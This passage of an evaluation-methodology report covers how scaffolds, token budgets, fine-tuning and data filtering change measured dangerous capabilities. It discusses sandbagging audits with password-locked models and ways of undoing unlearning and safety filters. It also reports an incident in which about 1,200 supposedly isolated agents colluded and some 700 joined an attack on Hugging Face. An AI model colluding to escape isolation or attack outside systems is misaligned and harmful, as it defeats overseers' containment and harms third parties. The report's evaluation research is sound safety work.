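Codex and Claude Code are popular with programmers, who normally supervise them and can correct their mistakes. METR's tests run without human input, which may explain why these products did not improve results here. In the logs, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept following a plan after finding that it led to a poor solution.

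METR concluded only that the commercial scaffolds make no "huge difference", and it published no upper limit on how much better they could be. It thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 adapted to Codex, might do better in that scaffold, but it doubted the gain would be more than twofold. A much smaller gain might matter to a company whose model is just below a threshold.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, has similar limits. Vats and Golev ran two models through three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. With so few tasks, however, the 95% confidence interval for the largest gap runs from zero to 18 points. They also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same written instructions, including a shared guide to debugging and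 testing, which removed one of the ways scaffolds usually differ.

The scaffolds differed far more in token use. One used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, so it would presumably fall behind under a tight token budget. Part of that gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens, as Vats and Golev suggest. By their figures, the most token-efficient scaffold used only about 750 tokens per turn with one of the models, which is suspiciously few for an agent that has to reread its earlier work at every turn.

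The most informative comparison is *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which ran seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. Liu and Han also reran the same combinations unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance. The main comparisons used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs that agents have to fix.

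On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as running the same scaffold again. Changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the difference was no more than 5 points, with 90% confidence, in eight of the 12 comparisons between scaffolds on the same model. Averaged over four models, the scaffolds Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

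Without the reruns, Liu and Han could have reported an effect that was not there. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. In another run of the same configurations, the two scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other, and with both runs combined the difference was no longer significant. A small set of tasks can also hide a real effect. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks they would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

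Some pairings of model and scaffold showed larger effects. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about OpenCode's effect on the other.

### Why some changes matter much more than others

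The large gains in the 2024 hacking studies came mostly from fixing serious handicaps. Meta's set-up did not let models run anything or reason in writing, and the original InterCode scaffold showed the agent only its last five commands and cut their output short. All the scaffolds that METR, Vats and Golev, and Liu and Han compared already let a model act, see the result and try something else. A model with a command line can usually write many of the tools that a more elaborate scaffold provides. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its command line in another, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one each time.

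Modern scaffolds can still have faults that stop a capable model from finishing. Qwen3.8-27B probably did badly in OpenCode because the scaffold ended the attempt when a reply reached the maximum length, whereas Claude Code prompted it to continue. OpenCode ended 34 attempts this way, and all but one failed. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Evaluators can look for such faults by reading failed runs, as METR did, before concluding that a model lacks the ability.

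A scaffold can also work well for one model and poorly for another. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark team's standard scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, before the team corrected any grading errors. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in the standard scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or the standard scaffold's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have begun to hinder stronger ones.

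METR had tested the same model in the same commercial scaffold and found no benefit. The two results are compatible, because METR compared Claude Code with a simple loop that already suited Opus 4.5, and used different tasks. Whether Claude Code helps Opus 4.5 therefore depends on what it replaces.

The CORE-Bench team had stated its own inertness assumption. It expected models and scaffolds to be only loosely connected, so that one standard scaffold would allow fair comparisons between models, and it was surprised when this failed. Testing Claude Code with Opus 4.1 would have supported the assumption, which failed only with a newer model.

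Starace's results don't fit this explanation neatly. Models could browse and run code in his ReAct scaffold, and the scaffold worked, but Opus still did at least 14 points worse with it. The unwieldy browser may have been a handicap comparable to those in the hacking studies. A rerun with the search tool in all three scaffolds would show whether it was.

It is also unclear how far the small differences apply to dangerous capabilities. They come mostly from programming tasks, which the scaffolds were built for and which matter commercially to developers. Vats and Golev included six security tasks, but the agents passed only 8 to 17% of them, too few to tell the scaffolds apart. None of these studies added specialist tools, such as software for analysing compiled programs, to a scaffold that already worked. Naptime suggests that such tools could matter, but it can't separate their effect from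 the effect of giving the model room to reason.

If an agent already has a working command line, enough turns and room to reason, switching it to another good general scaffold will probably move its score by less than 5 points on average. A change of that size would be inert for a model 30 points below its threshold. If the model were only 10 points below, the evaluator would have to test it in more than one scaffold, because differences of 8 to 14 points do occur and nobody can yet predict which pairings of model and scaffold will produce them.

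### Isolation in the test environment

The test environment can add capability too, sometimes without the evaluators knowing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a cyber evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another and together achieved things that none could have achieved alone. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any score from those runs would partly measure the group's capability instead of an individual agent's.

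Liu and Han gave agents internet access in their early runs. In 71% of attempts, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair for the bug they were supposed to fix. Liu and Han threw those runs away and blocked the agents' access to everything except the model.

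## Inference budgets

Evaluators capped tokens, turns, time or spending to keep tests affordable and comparable, implicitly assuming that a higher cap would make little difference. Until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed the results of hacking tests. Models lost track of their own work, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches, so longer runs mostly just cost more. When METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, the result also barely changed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written in March 2026 with the AI security company Irregular, describes the evaluators' assumption and reports that it appears to have been breaking down for frontier models since November 2025.

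The two organisations each tested models released before and during that month on part of their private collections of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The recent models productively used 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow, and solved some tasks that no model had solved before. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

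The older models improved substantially too, though by less. The assumption may therefore have been weaker before November 2025 than it seemed, and some early plateaus may have come from scaffolds that couldn't support a long attempt. AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold. But it ran old and new models in the same type of scaffold, so the difference between them probably comes from the models.

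### How a model uses a larger budget

A model can use extra tokens for one long attempt or several separate ones. In a long attempt, an agent can look for another password if the one it stole doesn't work, or read the error and fix its code if its exploit crashes the target. Separate attempts help when an early mistake is hard to undo.

Long attempts use tokens quickly because an agent normally rereads its history at every turn, and AISI's totals include everything the model reads. With 100,000 tokens of history, a budget of 2.5 million allows only about 25 more turns, while 50 million allows about 500.

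The history also has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Compaction shortens the history. The model summarises its earlier work, and the scaffold replaces the full record with the summary. In AISI's technical study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the scaffold compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among the models tested.

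Compaction and budget can interact, as the debugger and the larger budget did in the earlier invented example. Without compaction, an agent may fill its context window long before it reaches a high token cap. An evaluator who raised only the cap would then wrongly conclude that budget was inert. AISI's study used compaction throughout, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depended on compaction.

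Feedback also affects performance. In the study, models could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and in half of the runs the scaffold indicated whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Hackers often get similar feedback without extra effort, because they can see whether a break-in worked. Someone who asks a model for a laboratory procedure may need weeks to find out whether it was right.

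The study also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, giving credit if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one. Splitting the budget began to help at a total of around 220,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but not until 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. Ten attempts with a low cap are a poor substitute for one long attempt when the task needs sustained work.

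### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. Tasks that take people longer also took agents more tokens. AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would hardly affect a ten-minute task, but could end an attempt at a ten-hour task well before the agent could finish. Evaluators would record a failure whether the agent lacked the ability or ran out of tokens.

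AISI estimates a model's time horizon at an 80% success rate. For frontier models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

Raising the cap also makes progress look faster. A low cap has little effect on an older model's score if the model would have failed anyway, but it can greatly reduce a newer model's score. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. A change of that size would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half months.

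The figure of 14 hours is uncertain. In May 2026 the longest task in AISI's suite took experts 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that success rates without the low cap were then too high for AISI to calculate time horizons. AISI's later estimate relies on a fitted curve, which at 14 hours extends beyond the longest task in the May suite. The evidence that the cap lowers the estimate is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours.

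The number of tokens a long task requires can also fall as models improve. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. The cap alone therefore explained GPT-5.5's failures on the sixth task, but it was inert for Mythos Preview on all six.

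AISI keeps the cap of 2.5 million tokens for this measure so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. This is reasonable for tracking a trend, but concluding that a model is incapable of something requires results from a much higher cap.

### Budgets in simulated network attacks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model had finished it on less than 30 million tokens.

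AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a simulated industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The 59% appears to be a relative increase, since Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones at 10 million tokens and, by AISI's later figures, about 16 at 100 million, a rise of roughly 60%.

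Eighteen months of model progress raised the average at 10 million tokens by about eight steps, from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6. Increasing the budget tenfold added another six steps and required no technical skill from the person running the attack.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts capped at 100 million tokens each. Its performance was still improving at the cap. A few weeks later, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved the industrial range, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

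AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in every completed run. AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. The quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), although an error in the set-up gave the model a head start.

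AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range in July 2026 at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model that anyone can download. At these prices, it is hard to dismiss large budgets as unrealistic. If an evaluator leaves out such a run because of its cost, an attacker would probably still be willing to pay for it.

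### From 5% to 30%

AISI and Irregular illustrate the problem with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.6 doublings, so the success rate would rise by an average of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

AISI found that success rates on its cyber tasks rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling. If that holds here, the success rate in per cent at a budget of B tokens is

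S(B) = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(B / 2,000,000)

Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model's success rate reaches 20%. The test with 2 million tokens puts the model 15 points below that threshold, but by this formula the model reaches it at about 14 million tokens. With 50 million tokens the model can reach 30%, so the low-budget test would miss any threshold above 5% and up to 30%.

If the threshold were 50%, raising the cap to 50 million tokens would not change the conclusion. The developer would then have to consider whether somebody might use even more. Extending the line gives about 53% at a billion tokens. That budget is large but plausible, because a model has already used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing software from scratch.

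The straight line can't be right everywhere, though, because it gives a success rate below zero under about 1 million tokens and above 100% beyond about 400 billion. Two points also don't determine how the success rate changes between them. The model might reach 30% at 10 million tokens and then stop improving, or stay at 5% until 40 million and then improve quickly.

Performance curves seem to flatten at large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank with each further increase. An evaluator who extrapolated from the steepest part of such a curve would overestimate capability at larger budgets.

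Extrapolating from runs with small token budgets can also underestimate a model's capability, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the same model had scored 4% with 500,000 tokens and 5% with 2 million, a gain of half a point per doubling, extending that trend would predict only about 7% at 50 million, far below the actual 30%. This could happen if most runs spend their first few million tokens exploring the network, so that hardly any of the runs with small budgets reach the stage where they could succeed.

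### Where extra budget adds little

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* also covered areas outside hacking. It tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five public benchmarks, mostly with budgets well above the usual ones. The table compares each benchmark's typical cap, or the upper end of the range where published caps vary, with the highest cap tested.

| Benchmark | Typical cap (tokens) | Highest cap tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
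|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Whether a budget increase looks inert depends heavily on the starting budget. The typical caps on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were already high, and the study less than doubled them, so the small gains there don't show that budget is unimportant for programming. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%.

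HealthBench is a better example of an inert budget. Raising its token cap more than 600-fold produced almost no gain, and all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. The models answering HealthBench's medical questions had no tools and no patient to examine. The study also mentions other possible reasons, such as a grader that couldn't detect further improvement.

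Even on HealthBench, some ways of using tokens helped. Splitting the same total budget into ten separate attempts raised the share of questions with a good answer from 50% to 78%. The higher figure assumes that somebody can pick out the best answer, which may be difficult. The study found that models often gave a good answer to these questions and then replaced it with a worse one.

Such reversals don't appear in the study's capability curves, because a run keeps full credit for its best answer from the moment it first reaches it. This rule makes sense for hacking, since later mistakes don't undo the theft of a file. On other tasks, it can hide cases where extra tokens make the answer worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two older open models up to 16,000 tokens to reason about competition mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell.

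AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens on average than their predecessors, but do worse on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. This is compatible with AISI's finding of larger average gains if newer models keep improving for longer at a similar rate before they level off.

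A budget can also affect one conclusion and be inert for another. In July 2026 AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. With 2.5 million tokens per task, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. When AISI raised the budget to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, the open models still matched the same closed models. The low cap understates how well models can hack, but it did not change AISI's estimate of the lag on these tasks.

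### Choosing a budget

A single long run is fairly cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost close to $100 per run. But evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. At $10 per run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500 for one model.

Irregular proposes as a guide the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at very small budgets, because attempts rarely succeed, and falls as the budget grows. Eventually it rises again, when most of the extra tokens go to runs that can no longer recover. AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget at which the cost per success is lowest.

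That budget shows what an attack would cost someone who spends efficiently, but it may not show everything the model can do. Suppose a model never solves a task with 5 million tokens. With 20 million it succeeds 10% of the time at $4 per run, or $40 per success. With 50 million it succeeds 20% of the time at $10 per run, or $50 per success. The cost per success is lowest at 20 million tokens, but an evaluator who stopped there would record half the success rate the model reaches at 50 million. If the threshold is 15%, the evaluator would conclude that the model falls below it, yet a determined attacker would probably pay the extra $10 per success.

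AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget rises. It has not yet found such a budget for its own capture-the-flag suite, where all ten models in the technical study were still improving at 50 million tokens.

A plateau would not settle the question by itself, because a limit on turns or poor handling of the agent's history can also cause one. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell from the model's progress whether the next step was too difficult or the model couldn't sustain a long operation. How runs end gives some indication of the cause. When models received no feedback on their answers, 34% of runs on TerminalBench ended because they ran out of tokens, so a higher cap might well have helped. On FrontierMath, 6% did, and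 the other runs stopped after the model had begun to repeat itself.

Evaluators can free up some of the budget needed for longer runs by cutting unnecessary repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program that ends the repeats once the estimated score is precise or stable enough. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved 57 to 97% of planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. Stopping early is riskier for dangerous capabilities, where a single rare success may be what the evaluators are looking for, so the program requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

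AISI recommends that evaluators publish the whole capability curve, so readers can see whether the score was still rising at the budget limit. METR (2026) likewise treats ability as a curve of score against spending, and expects today's agents to level off sooner than people on most tasks. Many published results don't state the budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* examined 61 sources, including papers, company reports and leaderboards, on its five public benchmarks, and found that 42 gave no token limit.

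## Fine-tuning and retrieval

A larger budget does not help a model that refuses every request, and it may do little for one that never learned the facts a task requires. But users can train a model further or give it the missing text. Evaluators who do neither are assuming that neither would raise the model's capability enough to change their conclusion. Whether they are right depends largely on why the model failed.

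Three models could each score 5% on the same biology questions for different reasons, and the scores alone would not distinguish them. One has learned the answers, but its developer has trained it to refuse. Another learned the answers, but its developer then tried to erase them, which researchers call unlearning. The third never learned them, because its developer filtered the relevant texts out of its training data.

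*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to perform well, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, the refusing model possesses the capability and the filtered model doesn't. The unlearned model might possess it, if somebody could find the right prompt.

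The definition leaves out what a model could do after fine-tuning, so it suits models that people can use only through the developer's own service but is too narrow for models that anyone can download and retrain. It also leaves out the dictionary, which almost any user can paste into the prompt. A developer who says a model lacks a dangerous capability has to mean that the model would still fail with the training and documents its likely users could provide.

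### Models that refuse

OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, so the score wasn't evidence that it lacked the knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the model passed the experts' score of about 20% after OpenAI trained it further. That training taught it to comply with unsafe requests and also improved its biology, so compliance doesn't account for the whole rise.

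Training a model to comply affects an evaluation's results only if the model was refusing. One model refused requests in a biology evaluation but never in OpenAI's hacking tests, so this training changed its biology results and was inert for the hacking tests. Evaluators can usually tell whether a model is refusing by reading its replies.

Some refusals come from filters around the model. In 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the company's biological content filters switched off. On three of four knowledge benchmarks, the version intended for launch scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested, according to the nonprofit's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. With the filters on, the scores would have depended partly on what the filters blocked.

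### Knowledge suppressed after training

Unlearning methods adjust a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it does badly on one subject and normally on everything else. In *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues tested leading methods against five attacks that changed only the input and six that changed the model itself. The team, which included researchers from AISI, could undo the unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the weights, and training a model from scratch takes many thousands. Sixteen steps are probably too few to teach a model a subject, which suggests that the models had kept most of the knowledge they seemed to have lost.

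Fine-tuning is also useful to developers who don't let anyone else fine-tune their models. Che and colleagues found that the success of attacks on the model itself gave a conservative estimate of how well new attacks through the input would work. A developer can therefore fine-tune its own model to judge whether the suppression is likely to withstand prompts nobody has tried yet.

Fine-tuning on harmless text can also restore suppressed knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on general text unrelated to biology. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own documents could presumably disable such a safeguard without noticing.

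Suppressed knowledge can return even without further training. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, so it can run on cheaper hardware. This normally makes the model slightly worse, if it changes anything. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantized models that they had made unlearn news articles and the Harry Potter books. At full precision, models given unlearning methods designed to protect their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. After compression to 4 bits per weight, they retained 83%.

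The cause is rounding. In a simple form of quantization, a weight w becomes

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group. Unlearning methods usually change each weight very little, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose the largest weight is 1 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.300 to 0.305. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.125 and both values round to 0.25, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is about 0.008 and the values round to about 0.297 and 0.305, so they stay different. If enough weights round to the values they would have had without unlearning, the model regains the knowledge.

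Researchers have since designed unlearning methods to address this problem. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a similar explanation and proposes unlearning that takes the later rounding into account. *KUDA* (2026) presents another method and reports no consistent recovery of knowledge after compression to 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit compression reduced some models' general performance. The 2024 result therefore doesn't hold for all unlearning methods. A method that withstands compression may still not withstand fine-tuning, which can change the weights much more.

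Evaluators might never think to test compression, because people use it to save money and expect it to reduce performance slightly. But many people run downloaded models in compressed form. Developers who rely on unlearning can easily check the compressed versions by repeating the same test.

### Experiments with locked models

Researchers know of only a few natural cases in which ordinary prompts fail to reveal a model's ability. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore created artificial cases with the password-locked models described earlier, which behave like a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. They fine-tuned these models without the password and compared the results with the models' performance when given the password. The difference showed how much of a known ability each kind of fine-tuning had failed to recover.

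On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematical problems, fine-tuning on one correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Training on examples from one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

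Fine-tuning was less reliable without good examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, scores often stayed well below the level the model reached with the password, however many examples there were. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers it produces itself. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Evaluators would have the same difficulty with a dangerous skill that no human expert could demonstrate.

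In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and locked two of them. A second team then tried to identify the locked models. It prompted the models, read their answers and measured their internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. When the second team was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

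Training on one correct example from the test itself restored full performance in every locked model. But it also raised the scores of some models that were not locked, so the team still misclassified most of them. These errors matter less in a dangerous capability evaluation, where evaluators mainly want to know how high a model can score, whatever was keeping its score down.

Whether fine-tuning worked depended on the choice of examples. Taylor and colleagues found that neither training on tasks where the models were not underperforming nor training them not to refuse unlocked the models. Greenblatt and colleagues saw little benefit from examples in a subject the lock did not cover. An evaluator could therefore fine-tune a model on a related task, see no gain, and wrongly conclude that fine-tuning is inert.

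Both groups caution that a real model might hide its abilities in ways that are harder to undo than a simple password rule. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a lock that also changes the model's internal representations, on the assumption that this makes the lock harder to break. The paper also describes a simple technique that partly recovers a hidden capability without training. Prompting and similar methods can therefore reveal some hidden capability, but evaluators can't tell from a partial recovery how much remains hidden.

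### Knowledge left out of training

A model needs more fine-tuning if it never learned the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the training documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on WMDP-Bio, a set of fairly harmless questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the test, they did no better than chance.

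The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which had quickly disabled circuit breaking, did not improve the filtered models' biology scores.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect data to be a greater obstacle than computing power. The full WMDP collection of tests and texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection could be harder to assemble.

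#### Protein models

Protein language models learn patterns in the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as text models learn patterns in words. Some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data to make the models harder to misuse. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied how much this filtering lowers performance and how easily someone could reverse it. They trained models of the same design with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

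They tested whether the models could fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which parts of a protein touch despite being far apart in the sequence. The table gives results on viral proteins for the three largest model sizes. The mutation score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutations in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. The costs for the two smaller models are calculated by applying the study's prices to the amount of computing it reports.

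| Parameters | Fall in mutation score | Fall in contact prediction (percentage points) | Computing cost to restore sequence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | Not significant | 1.6 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.068 | 1.7 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.124 | 2.8 | $47 to $79 |

Filtering had more effect on larger models because they would otherwise have learned more about viruses. From the smallest model size to the largest, viral mutation scores improved only 36% as much with filtering as without it. Scores on non-viral proteins improved 99% as much.

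Fine-tuning on the missing proteins almost entirely restored both sequence prediction and mutation prediction. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost at most $79. If the cost kept growing roughly in proportion to model size, restoring a model a hundred times larger would take about $5,000 to $8,000 of computing. That extrapolates a long way from a few small models, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Their estimate excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, though for proteins most of the data is public.

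Training the largest filtered model to predict mutations in non-viral proteins, using data that the filter allowed, raised its score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before the same training. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single family of models, which does relatively poorly on viral proteins in the first place. Their tests measure prediction, and nobody has worked out how scores on them relate to the ability to cause harm. The study shows that fine-tuning can cancel the effect of this filter with few resources, but not that either version of the model is dangerous.

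#### The Evo 2 genome model

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the model's 7-billion-parameter version on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others.

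When the fine-tuning data included close relatives of the test species, the model learned to predict that species' sequences about as well as harmless sequences from its original training data. This took at most 50 steps, or less than an hour on one processor. The results were much weaker when Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus, a group of related species. In one case the model's prediction measure improved by about 20% after 1,000 steps, and in the other it showed no significant improvement after 2,000. An attacker would therefore need data on fairly close relatives of the virus in question, though not necessarily on the virus itself.

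About 29 processor-hours of fine-tuning also raised the model's score for predicting the effects of mutations from 0.034 to 0.164. But Wei and colleagues reached 0.159 without fine-tuning, by using a small set of measured mutations to fit a simple formula to the model's internal activity. They conclude that the filtered model may already have contained much of the relevant knowledge.

The second result needs some caution because the measured mutations themselves supplied information. Wei and colleagues repeated the procedure with a Llama text model that had not been trained on genomes. Evo 2 scored 52.8% higher, which implies a score of about 0.10 for Llama. Most of the 0.159 may therefore have come from the fitting rather than from what Evo 2 had learned about viruses. Wei and colleagues also stress that all these correlations are modest and don't show that the model poses a real-world threat.

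#### Why filtering lasted longer in one study

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering resisted fine-tuning in language models, while Maiwald and colleagues reversed it in protein models for less than $80. The results conflict less than they seem to. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning runs would cost only about $50, so the language models had resisted only a cheap attack. The protein models took up to about 1.4 billion tokens of training to recover, whereas O'Brien and colleagues stopped at about 300 million. Text and protein tokens are not equivalent, but the language models might also have recovered with more training.

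The two studies also used different data for fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues trained the models on the proteins that the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 documents, probably a small part of what their broad filter had removed. Filtering seems to withstand fine-tuning much better than unlearning does, but a developer can't assume that fine-tuning is inert if an attacker could obtain most of the missing data.

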